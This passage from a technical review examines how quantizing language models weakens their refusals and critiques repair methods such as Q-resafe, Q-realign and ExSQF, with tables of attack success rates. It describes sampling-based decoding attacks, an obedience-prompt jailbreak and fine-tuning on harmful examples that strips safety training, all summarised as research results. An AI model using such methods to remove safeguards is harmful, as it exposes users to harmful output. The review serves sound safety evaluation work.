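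| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 | 55.6% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 | 50.0% | Finer scales | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 | 76.9% | Finer scales | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The claim of recovering up to 97% of lost alignment describes the best cases. The method recovered 52% to 98% in the eight models with substantial losses, and the ninth had lost under 1% of its refusals. These are still large effects, and the method also restored 97% of lost refusals in OLMo-2, which was not used to design it.

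PCR alone does not determine the remedy, since Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B have nearly equal PCR values but each received a different remedy. Protecting more layers does not always work better. In Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two, so Xu and colleagues recommend trying several settings.

The memory overhead is also higher than the reported 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for Phi-3.5-mini, which are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). A 16-bit layer takes four times the space of a 4-bit layer, so Qwen's cache grows by 21%. Phi's other layers are at 3 bits, so its cache averages about 9.1 bits per number, three times the size of a plain 3-bit cache.

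### Whether the choice of weights matters

Protecting randomly chosen weights would also help. In the margin formula, randomly removing 60% of the rounding errors removes 60% of the change in the margin on average. If compliance changes in proportion, as it roughly did when Kaya scaled the rounding error up and down, random protection would cut the 7.3-point rise in Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR under AWQ at temperature 0.95 to about 2.9 points. With *Q-resafe*'s protection, the rise was 0.8 points, a reduction of 6.5. If *Q-resafe* kept 60% of the weights, its method of scoring which weights to protect may account for only about 2 points of that reduction.

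At a 1% share, random protection would remove about 1% of the rise, so a large gain there would be strong evidence for the scoring. The smallest share that Al Hakim and colleagues tested was 20%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share made little difference to safety:

| Share at 16 bits | ASR, Do-Not-Answer | ASR, HEx-PHI | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain AWQ) | 6.0 | 9.0 | 75.9 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 6.7 | 73.8 |
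| 40% | 5.1 | 7.0 | 76.1 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 7.3 | 75.7 |
| 100% (original) | 6.1 | 9.7 | 76.5 |

All three protected builds have a lower ASR than both plain AWQ and the original model. If protection worked by preserving the original's refusals, ASR should approach the original's as the share of protected weights grows. The build with 20% of its weights protected uses 6.4 bits per weight, less than an 8-bit model, but it scores about 2 points below plain AWQ on SafetyBench.

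The choice of score has no consistent effect on these results. Al Hakim and colleagues also used *Q-resafe*'s SNIP score to select the same shares of weights for protection. The SNIP builds had a lower ASR on Do-Not-Answer at every share (3.4% to 4.0%) and a higher ASR on HEx-PHI (8.0% to 9.3%). The two scores treat large weights very differently, so the similar overall results suggest that exactly which weights are protected may matter little at these shares.

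Two comparisons at equal memory show that the choice of weights to protect can matter. Al Hakim and colleagues reversed their fairness score, so that it protected the 60% of weights most important to general text relative to fairness, and fairness was worse than with plain AWQ. They ran this check only for fairness, not safety, and it compares their selection with its opposite rather than with a random selection.

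In the other comparison, on the cache of Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. Keeping two layers chosen by their attention patterns, the 6th and 23rd, cut them only to 88.9%. On Mistral-7B, lost refusals were almost equal under the two strategies, at 10.4% and 9.8% respectively.

Those first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B probably affect far more than refusal. With a 6-bit cache, the model's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, and the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Protecting the layers may restore refusals mainly by keeping the model functional.

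*Q-resafe*'s results give slightly more support to the idea that some weights are specific to safety. AWQ lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, from 6.65 to 6.51. Protection reversed most of the rise in ASR but raised the MT-Bench score only to 6.52. On Gemma-7B, protection recovered 0.05 of the 0.11 points lost. Differences this small could be noise, and the doubts about where the rise in ASR came from also apply here.

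A direct test would fix the average at, say, 4.5 bits per weight, which allows about 4% of the weights to stay at 16 bits. It would choose those weights by a safety score, by a general importance score and at random, with several random draws, and compare the resulting models. If only the safety score preserved refusals while all the models kept similar general ability, that would support the premise. The test should also include an ordinary quantized model of equal size with smaller groups, since finer scales might protect refusals without any search for special weights.

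## Training the quantized model to refuse

Keeping weights at 16 bits only removes their rounding error. Training can change the weights' values, so it can restore refusals that a quantized model has already lost while leaving every weight at 4 bits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented one method that relies mainly on training at the machine-learning conference ICML, in the paper *Q-resafe: Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*.

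### How Q-resafe repairs a build

Q-resafe needs a finished build, the full-precision original and a set of prompts. It works in four steps:

1. Both models answer each prompt. The original's reply becomes the preferred one of a pair, and the build's reply becomes the rejected one.
2. The SNIP score picks out the weights that matter most to the likelihood of the replies, by default the top 60%.
3. Training computes a correction to those weights that makes the preferred replies likelier relative to the rejected ones.
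4. The method rounds the correction to the build's own format and adds it to the stored weights.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat throughout training. Every 1,000 iterations the method scores the weights again, because the ranking shifts as the weights change.

#### The preference loss

The loss comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Let u be the change in the log-probability of the preferred reply since training began, and v the same change for the rejected reply. The loss for one pair is

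−ln σ(β(u − v)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and β sets the strength. Before training, u and v are both zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred reply's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected reply's by 3. Then β(u − v) is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474. Like other preference losses, this one depends only on the gap between the two changes.

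Chen and colleagues measure u and v from the unrepaired build to keep the model from drifting far from it. How well this works depends on β, which their appendix sets to 0.01. At that value, the changes of +2 and −3 lower the loss only to 0.668. With β at 0.1, the training signal falls to a fifth of its initial strength once u − v reaches 22. With β at 0.01, u − v must reach 220, so the model can move a long way before the signal weakens that much.

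#### Masked updates that round again

Q-resafe computes its correction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains two thinner matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. At rank 128, the value given in the appendix, A and B together hold about 1 million numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which itself holds 16.8 million. The main text instead gives a rank of 2,048, at which A and B hold as many numbers as the weight matrix.

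Small corrections have no immediate effect, because a correction of 0.04 rounds to zero on a grid with steps of 0.1. But A and B stay unrounded during training, like the master copy in ordinary QAT, so small changes can still add up. The finished build needs no separate adapter.

The mask may not limit training to the safety-critical weights. In a rank-1 example, the corrections to four weights are a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. If only the first weight is safety-critical, training can change it only through a₁ or b₁, but changing b₁ also changes a₂b₁, the correction to another weight. The method's formula prevents this by also masking the product, but the published algorithm omits that second mask. If the code follows the algorithm, training also changes weights that the score marked as unimportant.

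### What a pair teaches

Q-resafe labels a reply by which model wrote it and never checks what it contains. On a harmful request, this gives four cases:

| Original | Build | What the pair encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | Refusing |
| Refuses | Refuses | The original's wording of the refusal |
| Complies | Complies | The original's version of the harmful answer |
| Complies | Refuses | Complying |

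When both models refuse, training on the pair may not affect whether the quantized model refuses. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so if both replies open with "I cannot", the terms for that opening cancel out of the loss. Training then affects only the text after the replies diverge.

If the two refusals in a pair open differently, training on them can even make the quantized model less likely to refuse. Suppose it opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "I cannot" with 0.3 and "Sure" with 0.1, while the original model preferred "I cannot". Training could change these probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The loss falls because "I cannot" has become more likely relative to "Sorry", but the probability of "Sure" has tripled.

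Based on Kaya's labels, pairs built from Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies would push towards refusal in 12% of cases and towards compliance in 6%, while the other 82% would mostly teach wording. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose build refused more jailbreaks than the original, 54 pairs would teach compliance and 13 would teach refusal. Q-resafe's data would therefore train a build to copy the original's behaviour, whether the build refuses more or less than the original, even though Q-resafe's loss has no minimum at an exact copy.

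*Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) used the same pairing before Q-resafe, to restore conversational quality, and includes a proof that the original model's reply should be preferred. The proof assumes that the original model is ideal and compares each model's most likely reply. The original's reply is therefore better by definition, even when it complies with a harmful request. Q-resafe also samples its replies rather than using the most likely ones, so the guarantee does not hold for every pair.

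A stricter scheme would check the content. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) trains quantized models on mathematics using pairs that match a correct answer, which is preferred, with the quantized model's own wrong answer. The equivalent for refusal would keep only harmful requests that the original model refused and the quantized model answered, and add harmless requests that the original answered and the quantized model refused. It would need a judge model and many more prompts, since only about one in eight of the forced-start requests would yield a usable pair.

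### How many weights need to change

Chen and colleagues repaired a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it for one pass through UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They varied the share of weights that training could change. The original model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3% and an MT-Bench score of 6.65.

| Share of weights updated | ASR (%) | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
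|---|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Updating 60% of the weights lowers the attack success rate (ASR) nearly as much as updating all of them, in a little over half the time. Updating 20% still leaves the ASR at 13.9%, which is evidence against the idea that refusal depends on a small set of weights identifiable by the score.

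The jump from 1.6% to 42.2% shows the value of repair training, though Chen and colleagues take it as proof that identifying critical weights matters. The model at 42.2% had no repair training, and the one at 1.6% was trained without weight selection. To show the value of selection, the comparison would have to include a model with a random 60% of its weights trained.

The unrepaired build was probably made with QLoRA, which freezes quantized weights and trains LoRA adapters on top. The paper's QLoRA build has the same MT-Bench score and an ASR of 42.3%. At 8 bits, the QLoRA build's ASR is 41.7%, so fine-tuning apparently accounts for most of the lost refusals and rounding for very few. If so, the main result, like Q-realign's, is better read as repair of a model damaged by fine-tuning.

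It is also unclear how training on ordinary conversations restores refusal. Both models would answer nearly all UltraChat prompts, so almost no pair would contain a refusal. Learning the original's style may also restore its refusals, much as contrastive quantization works from Wikipedia text, but nobody has shown this. Nor is it clear why the repaired model scores higher on MT-Bench than the original it is supposed to imitate. The appendix mentions two GPT-based systems that played user and assistant to generate training pairs. That may only describe how UltraChat was made, but if those replies were used in training, the repaired model learned partly from a stronger model.

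#### Compared with plain preference training

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two 4-bit builds for two epochs on Alpaca instructions, one with QLoRA and the other with LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights with simulated rounding. Each cell gives the ASR after repair and the GPU-hours.

| Starting build | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain DPO | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 12.4%, 8.4 h | 1.5%, 9.6 h | 1.6%, 1.2 h |
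| QLoRA | 26.9%, 3.4 h | 2.4%, 3.8 h | 2.4%, 1.2 h |

Q-resafe matched plain DPO in an eighth of the time on one quantized version and about a third on the other. The reported speedup is larger than a mask alone would explain, because each training step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse, which suggests that the rejected replies carry useful information.

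### Benign and harmful training data

When a quantizer fine-tunes the model, the data it uses can make the model less safe. Chen and colleagues tested this with three kinds of data: UltraChat conversations, ten examples that tell the model to be an absolutely obedient agent, and up to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench paired with harmful replies. The table gives the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat in percent. All versions except the first are 4-bit.

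| Method | UltraChat | 10 obedience examples | 10 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, fine-tuned | – | 68.2 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 | 93.8 |
| QLoRA | 42.5 | 83.4 | 85.3 | 95.7 |
| Q-resafe | 1.8 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.1 |

Gemma-7B-Instruct shows the same pattern. With 100 harmful examples, its ASR was 70.0% after 16-bit fine-tuning and 11.0% with Q-resafe, compared with 9.2% for the original model.

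The other quantizers train on the harmful replies in the dataset, while Q-resafe takes only the prompts and generates both the preferred and the rejected replies itself. On a harmful request, the preferred reply is usually the original model's refusal, so a list of harmful requests becomes good safety data. These results therefore don't show that Q-resafe resists harmful replies. A company whose own dataset contains harmful replies would still have to fine-tune on them to teach the model its task, and could use Q-resafe to repair the model only afterwards.

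The harmful training requests and the test requests also come from the same dataset, AdvBench. If the test set still contained the training requests, Q-resafe would have trained the model to refuse up to 100 of its 520 prompts. For the obedience examples, the test used a system prompt that orders the model to obey without deviation, so those figures combine the effects of training and a jailbreak. None of the tests measures over-refusal, although training with a DPO loss can make a model refuse more often than the original did.

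### Mismatched decoding in the audit

Chen and colleagues open with an audit in which 4-bit AWQ appears to raise Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from 0.3% to 42.4%. The two numbers come from different tests. The original's 0.3% is its ordinary ASR on AdvBench, while AWQ's 42.4% comes from a decoding attack, which changes how the model samples its tokens to get harmful replies. Under the same attack the original already complies with many requests:

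| Sampling | Original's ASR (%) | Rise with 8-bit AWQ | Rise with 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 |

In matched settings, the rise at 4 bits is between 4.5 and 17.3 points, far below the 42 points implied by the headline figures. For Gemma, it is between 5.7 and 7.5 points. Llama's average rise is 11.8 points at 4 bits and 10.0 at 8 bits, which strengthens the earlier suspicion that the AWQ builds differ from the original by more than rounding.

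The mismatch also undermines the paper's comparison of PTQ with QAT. Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT preserves more safety when the training data is benign, because LLM-QAT's ASR is 16.9% and AWQ's is 42.4%. But they tested LLM-QAT without the decoding attack. Elsewhere the paper lists 17.4% for 4-bit AWQ, which would reduce the gap to 0.5 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

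Many developers fine-tune a model after quantizing it, because this takes much less memory. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that such models lose their safety training faster than 16-bit ones and proposes a remedy called ExSQF. The paper attributes the problem to rounding error, which first shifts the model's safety and then distorts its path during training.

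Rounding could make a model lose its refusals sooner during fine-tuning in two ways. First, it could shrink the model's initial margin in favor of refusing. Suppose rounding lowers this margin from 0.8 to 0.3. If fine-tuning reduces the margin by 0.001 per step, the original model stops refusing after 800 steps and the quantized model after 300. Second, training computes its gradients at the rounded weights, so each step goes in a slightly different direction than it would at 16 bits. If this raised the loss of margin to 0.0015 per step, the quantized model would stop refusing after 200 steps.

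ExSQF addresses the first stage when it initializes the LoRA adapters. The product of an adapter's two matrices normally starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with the full rounding error in place. ExSQF instead computes the starting values from the rounding error combined with a projection onto safety-related directions. A low-rank adapter can't cancel the whole error, but it can cancel the part that most affects refusals. In the earlier two-weight example, the refusal margin was 0.3 and its gradient was (6, −8). An error of (0.01, 0.07) lowers the margin by 0.5, to −0.2, so the model no longer refuses. Removing only the part of the error along the gradient leaves (0.04, 0.03). Half of the squared error remains, but it changes the margin by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so the model still refuses.

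For the second stage, a refinement step after training corrects the deviation that has built up. The paper's abstract claims that the method recovers safety better than any so far, even a safety-aware method applied to 16-bit models, while preserving performance on the new task. The abstract gives no figures.

Projection is an established idea for 16-bit models, and SafeLoRA uses it. *SaLoRA* (2025) instead adds a fixed module that keeps the adapters' contribution separate from the internal features the model uses on unsafe prompts.

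#### Does quantization make fine-tuning more dangerous?

Le found no sign of the extra vulnerability. Le fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, once at 16 bits and once after quantizing it with GPTQ. The attack success rate was 89.4% for the 16-bit model and 83.7% for the quantized one. With so many harmful examples, both models lost nearly all their refusals, so the test could not show which lost them faster.

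Chen and colleagues' tests do not clearly support ExSQF's premise. After training on ten harmful examples, the 16-bit model had an ASR of 50.0%, the 8-bit builds 65.4% to 83.2%, and the 4-bit builds 71.2% to 85.3%. If rounding error drove the difference, the 8-bit builds should have stayed close to the 16-bit model. The training methods also differed, and that may explain more of the gap than bit width does. A clean test would use the same adapters, data and number of steps at 16, 8 and 4 bits and measure refusal at intervals during training.

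Le's results with SafeLoRA are more encouraging. SafeLoRA lowered the ASR to 0.19% in both the 16-bit model and the GPTQ build, even though its projection came from unquantized models. The GPTQ build's summaries were nearly as good, with a ROUGE score (overlap with reference summaries) of 44.1 instead of 44.4. Le suspects that more aggressive quantization could make the projection inaccurate, but this experiment shows no such problem. It covers one model and does not test over-refusal.

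### Quantization-aware training and distillation

According to Al Hakim and colleagues, earlier work found mixed results for PTQ but consistently found that QAT weakens safety. The training data is a likely reason. Ordinary QAT continues training on a general dataset with the usual next-token loss, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals even at 16 bits.

In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) show how much QAT can change a model while its general quality appears intact. They trained two 4-bit versions of a 49-billion-weight NVIDIA chat model on about 0.3 billion tokens from its own instruction data, one with QAT and the other with quantization-aware distillation (QAD). QAD minimises the KL divergence between the quantized model's output probabilities and those of the 16-bit original.

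| Model | Cross-entropy on held-out text | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 0.408 | 0 |
| QAT | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| QAD | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The QAT model predicted the reference text exactly as well as the original, but its probabilities had moved far from the original's. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the original refuses with probability 0.9. A divergence of 0.311 would correspond to a drop to about 0.54, and one of 0.004 to a drop to about 0.87. Divergence varies from token to token, so the average can be low even when the few tokens that decide a refusal have changed a lot.

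QAT especially damaged skills learned through reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight reasoning model scored 63.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition at 16 bits, 58.7% after PTQ, 46.1% after QAT and 62.0% after QAD. The QAT data came from an earlier stage of the model's training, so it partly undid what reinforcement learning had added. Refusal often comes from the same late stages and may be just as vulnerable to QAT. Developers could instead repeat the reinforcement learning with rounding applied, but Xin and colleagues note that few have tried this to recover accuracy.

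Distillation also worked with incomplete data. Training the same model only on code brought its AIME score to 62.0%, as high as training on both mathematics and code. Refusal might likewise return without any harmful prompts in the training data, but Xin and colleagues tested only mathematics, science, coding, long documents and instruction following, none of which measures refusal. This is worth checking, given the evidence that a distilled model can stop answering "unknown". *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly examined how QAD affects a model's internal representations.

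### When the developer releases quantized weights

Some developers now train a model for low precision before they release it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that store most of their weights in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI applied this quantization during post-training, the same phase in which it taught the models to refuse. The card reports tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks, which OpenAI ran on the quantized weights. NVIDIA released several of its QAD models as 4-bit checkpoints, but Xin and colleagues' report on them contains no refusal test.

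When a developer trains the quantized model to refuse, training already includes the rounding, so if rounding breaks a refusal, the loss reflects it and training can correct it. The developer also tests the same weights that people download, so the audited model is the one in use. But users have no 16-bit original with the same safety training to compare against, so they can't count the refusals lost to quantization. Instead of limiting that loss, the developer has to set an absolute minimum for refusal and an absolute maximum for over-refusal.

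The advantage lasts only until someone changes the weights. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) notes that most published recipes for fine-tuning gpt-oss first convert it to 16 bits. Fine-tuning then produces a model that the developer never tested, and quantizing it again adds new rounding errors.

A user may want to change the refusals themselves. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* describes a recipe that converts gpt-oss-20b to 16 bits, fine-tunes it, and uses QAT to return it to 4 bits. On a task meant to reduce false refusals, the pass rate rose from 30% to 98%. Such a model should also be tested on harmful requests, since training that removes unnecessary refusals could remove necessary ones too.

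### Repair or a changed objective

Q-resafe takes unlabelled prompts and generates both replies itself, so its data requirement is lighter than Wee and colleagues suggest when they object that it needs extra curated data. They also say it suits only weight-only, mixed-precision formats, but Chen and colleagues applied it to a model quantized with LLM.int8(), which also rounds activations, and cut the model's ASR from 19.2% to 5.2%. Contrastive quantization needs less data than Q-resafe, since it uses 128 passages of Wikipedia text and generates no replies.

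The two approaches differ little in training time. Q-resafe's repair took 1.2 GPU-hours, contrastive quantization took 26 minutes for a model of the same size, and Q-realign took 1.4 GPU-hours on a slower card. Tan and colleagues argue that most developers have to quantize their models anyway, so recovering safety in that step avoids going back to fine-tuning. Full distillation takes the most compute, with between 0.3 and 6 billion training tokens in Xin and colleagues' experiments.

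Repairing a model after quantization is more flexible than changing the quantizer's objective. Repair works on models from many quantizers, while a changed objective has to be built into each one. A developer can also repeat the repair when a new jailbreak appears, and if the unquantized model is unavailable, another well-aligned model can supply the preferred replies. Training acts on the weights after rounding, whereas a method such as contrastive quantization leaves the final rounding to GPTQ, which may undo part of the benefit. A learned rotation or clipping limit can only produce roundings that the format allows.

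The same freedom makes it easier to overwrite other behaviour. Q-resafe's repaired build scored 7.1 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the original. That is an improvement, but it shows that a repair aimed at safety also changed ordinary conversation. For an untouched chat model that loses a few refusals at 4 bits, distillation on the original's own replies to harmful and borderline requests seems the safer first choice, because its training loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the original exactly. If the original is itself unsafe, distillation doesn't help, and the developer needs Q-realign's probes or preferred replies from a safer model.

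Q-resafe's pairing could also produce the borderline pairs that counter over-refusal, so nobody would have to write them. Wherever the quantized model has started to refuse a harmless question, the original model's helpful answer becomes the preferred reply. Chen and colleagues have not tested this.

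## How the methods hold across models and bit widths

Four safety-aware methods have enough published results to compare. In the table, "no" means none of the paper's listed benchmarks measures the behaviour.

| Method | Models | Largest | Bit widths | Main measure | Over-refusal tested | Jailbreaks tested | Independent rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-realign | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B | 9B | W8A16, W8A8, W4A16, W4A4 | ASR on AdvBench | No | No | None known |
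| Contrastive quantization | Llama-2-7B and 13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B | 13B | W4A4 | SafetyBench, with ASR on one model | No | No | None known |
| Critical Weight Protection | Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 8B | 4-bit, with 20% to 60% of weights at 16 bits | ASR, safe replies in three languages, SafetyBench | No | Sampling attacks only | None known |
| Q-resafe | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B | 7B | 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits | ASR on AdvBench | No | Sampling attacks and an obedience prompt | Weight selection only |

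Sampling attacks don't change the request, and none of the four methods has been reported as tested on requests disguised with a story or a role, a disguise many jailbreaks use. The table omits ExSQF because the abstract of *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* lists no models or bit widths. It also omits the key-value cache repair by Xu and colleagues because that method leaves the weights at 16 bits.

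Al Hakim and colleagues came closest to an independent replication when they used Q-resafe's SNIP score to choose which weights of Llama-3.1-8B to keep at 16 bits. They left out the preference training, which accounts for most of Q-resafe's effect. The other results for each method come from the people who proposed it.

### Scores from different papers

The methods can't be ranked by their published scores, because even the unquantized models score differently from paper to paper. Unquantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 62.6% on SafetyBench in the tests by Wee and colleagues and 76.5% in those by Al Hakim and colleagues, who used only the English questions. That gap is five times the contrastive method's largest gain. Attack success rates vary just as much, with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complying with 0.3% of AdvBench requests in the *Q-resafe* paper and with 16% of the 100 that Chhabra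 and Khalili used.

A model's SafetyBench score can also fall sharply while its attack success rate (ASR) barely rises. Al Hakim and colleagues' GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B fell 42 points on SafetyBench, to 34.7%, but its ASR rose only from 6.1% to 6.7% on Do-Not-Answer and from 9.7% to 11.0% on HEx-PHI. The contrastive method is evaluated mainly on SafetyBench and the other three methods on ASR, so this build would look far less safe than the original by the first measure but nearly as safe by the second.

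Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, since the prompts and the judge usually stay the same.

### Fewer bits

*Q-resafe* has the widest range of bit widths. The table gives the ASR of quantized copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent. The original's is 0.3%.

| Method | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
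| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 12.4 |

Q-resafe has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) at every bit width, but its relative advantage shrinks as bit width falls. AWQ raises ASR above the original model's, and Q-resafe avoids 91% of that rise at 4 bits, 81% at 3 bits and 68% at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the repaired model still complies with about one in eight harmful requests.

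A coarser grid could explain why the repair weakens. Over the same range of weights, the steps of a 2-bit grid are five times as wide as those of a 4-bit grid. A correction of 0.2 can be represented with steps of 0.1 but rounds to zero with steps of 0.5. On the coarser grid, training can make only large corrections, which are more likely to disturb other behaviour.

At 8 bits, where rounding should do little, AWQ's ASR is 10.2 points above the original's. This again suggests that something besides rounding separates the original from the other builds, and the system prompt may be the cause. The paper's appendix describes some prompts designed to produce safe replies and another that tells the model always to follow users' instructions, but doesn't make clear which one produced the original's 0.3%.

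Comparing each method with its own 8-bit build removes any such constant difference. From 8 bits to 4, ASR rises by 6.9 points with AWQ and 0.2 with Q-resafe. From 8 bits to 2, it rises by 28.1 points with AWQ and 10.8 with Q-resafe. Q-resafe therefore seems to offset nearly all of the increase at 4 bits and about 60% of it at 2 bits.

The paper doesn't state which quantizer produced the quantized models that Q-resafe repaired in this test. If it was QLoRA, the repair cut the ASR from 82.0% to 12.4% at 2 bits, a much larger reduction than the comparison with AWQ implies.

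Tan and colleagues tested Q-realign below 8 bits on one model, a Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful. Without a defence, its ASR was 44.2%. Q-realign lowered this to 8.7% at W8A8 and 13.6% at W4A16. MMLU accuracy was 48.3% without a defence, 47.8% at W8A8 and 45.4% at W4A16. The method still works with 4-bit weights, but less well and with a larger loss of accuracy. There is no ordinary W4A16 build of the same model for comparison, so the extra 5 points of ASR could come from refusals lost to rounding or from a weaker repair.

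### Lost refusals and general collapse

At very low precision, a model can stop refusing because it no longer writes coherent text. Suppose the original model refuses all of 500 harmful requests, while its 2-bit version refuses 300, complies with 60 and answers 140 with gibberish. A keyword detector that counts every non-refusal as a success gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, while a judge that recognises gibberish gives 12%. If a repair then turned all 140 incoherent replies into refusals, the keyword ASR would fall by 28 points, even though the model would still comply with the same 60 requests.

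Q-resafe's results at 3 and 2 bits come without any measure of general quality. The paper's main attack success rate (ASR) appears to rely on matching text in the replies. Chen and colleagues checked it against the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies, on AWQ builds under a sampling attack. The two methods gave ASRs of 42.4% and 41.5% at 4 bits, and 39.1% and 38.9% at 8 bits. The paper reports no such check at 3 or 2 bits, where incoherent replies are more likely.

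The classifier might not have settled the question anyway, since a HarmBench classifier labelled all the gibberish from the SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B as harmful. Tests at very low precision therefore need a separate label for incoherent replies. They should also count refusals directly and report how many lost refusals became harmful answers.

Low precision doesn't always make a model refuse fewer harmful requests or more safe ones. *QuantiBias* (2026) tested ordinary quantization on Qwen3.6-27B at bit widths from 16 down to 1.13 bits per weight. At every bit width, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and about 33% of the safe XSTest prompts. Accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the general knowledge test, fell only at the lowest precision, from 95.2% to 87.7%. But social bias in the model's open-ended writing was already rising between 4 bits and roughly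 2 bits, while its multiple-choice bias scores barely moved.

A safety-aware method would have almost nothing to restore on those direct requests. The 98% refusal rate also doesn't measure how the model would respond to jailbreaks, where more of its refusals are likely to be weak.

### The contrastive method on five models

Wee and colleagues' method builds on OSTQuant, so the natural question is how much of the SafetyBench loss under OSTQuant it recovers:

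recovered share = (contrastive − OSTQuant) / (original − OSTQuant)

The table gives SafetyBench scores in percent. The last column compares the contrastive build with the OSTQuant build by average score on 11 ordinary tasks, such as science questions and common-sense reasoning.

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | Contrastive | Recovered | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 2.6 of 5.1 points (51%) | +0.2 |
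| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 0.8 of 1.1 points (73%) | −1.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.5 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 0.3 of 0.8 points (about 40%) | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 0.3 of 2.9 points (10%) | −0.6 |

The figures for Llama-2-13B are unweighted averages of the seven category scores, so they can differ by a few tenths from an average over all questions.

Wee and colleagues claim the best SafetyBench score on all "safety-aligned models", a group that excludes Mistral-7B because it had no explicit safety training. On Mistral-7B, the contrastive build did slightly worse than OSTQuant on perplexity (7.42 versus 7.07) and on the average for ordinary tasks (62.9% versus 63.3%).

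#### Which gaps exceed sampling error

Part of each gap comes from the particular questions in the benchmark. If two builds answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the questions, the standard error of a small difference between their scores is about

√(d / n)

If Wee and colleagues used all 11,435 SafetyBench questions and d is 20%, the standard error is 0.42 points, and a gap must exceed about 0.8 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If d is 10%, the threshold is 0.6 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would raise the threshold to about 1.3 points.

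The 2.6-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B exceeds all of these thresholds. The 0.8-point gain on Llama-2-7B is borderline, and the 0.3-point gains on Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-13B are well within the error. The recovered shares are even less certain because the loss in the denominator has its own error, so a share of 73% is unreliable when the whole loss is only 1.1 points.

Sampling error also doesn't account for variation between quantized builds, so even a gap above the threshold could come from rounding that happened to be favorable in one build.

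#### The gain on Llama-2-7B

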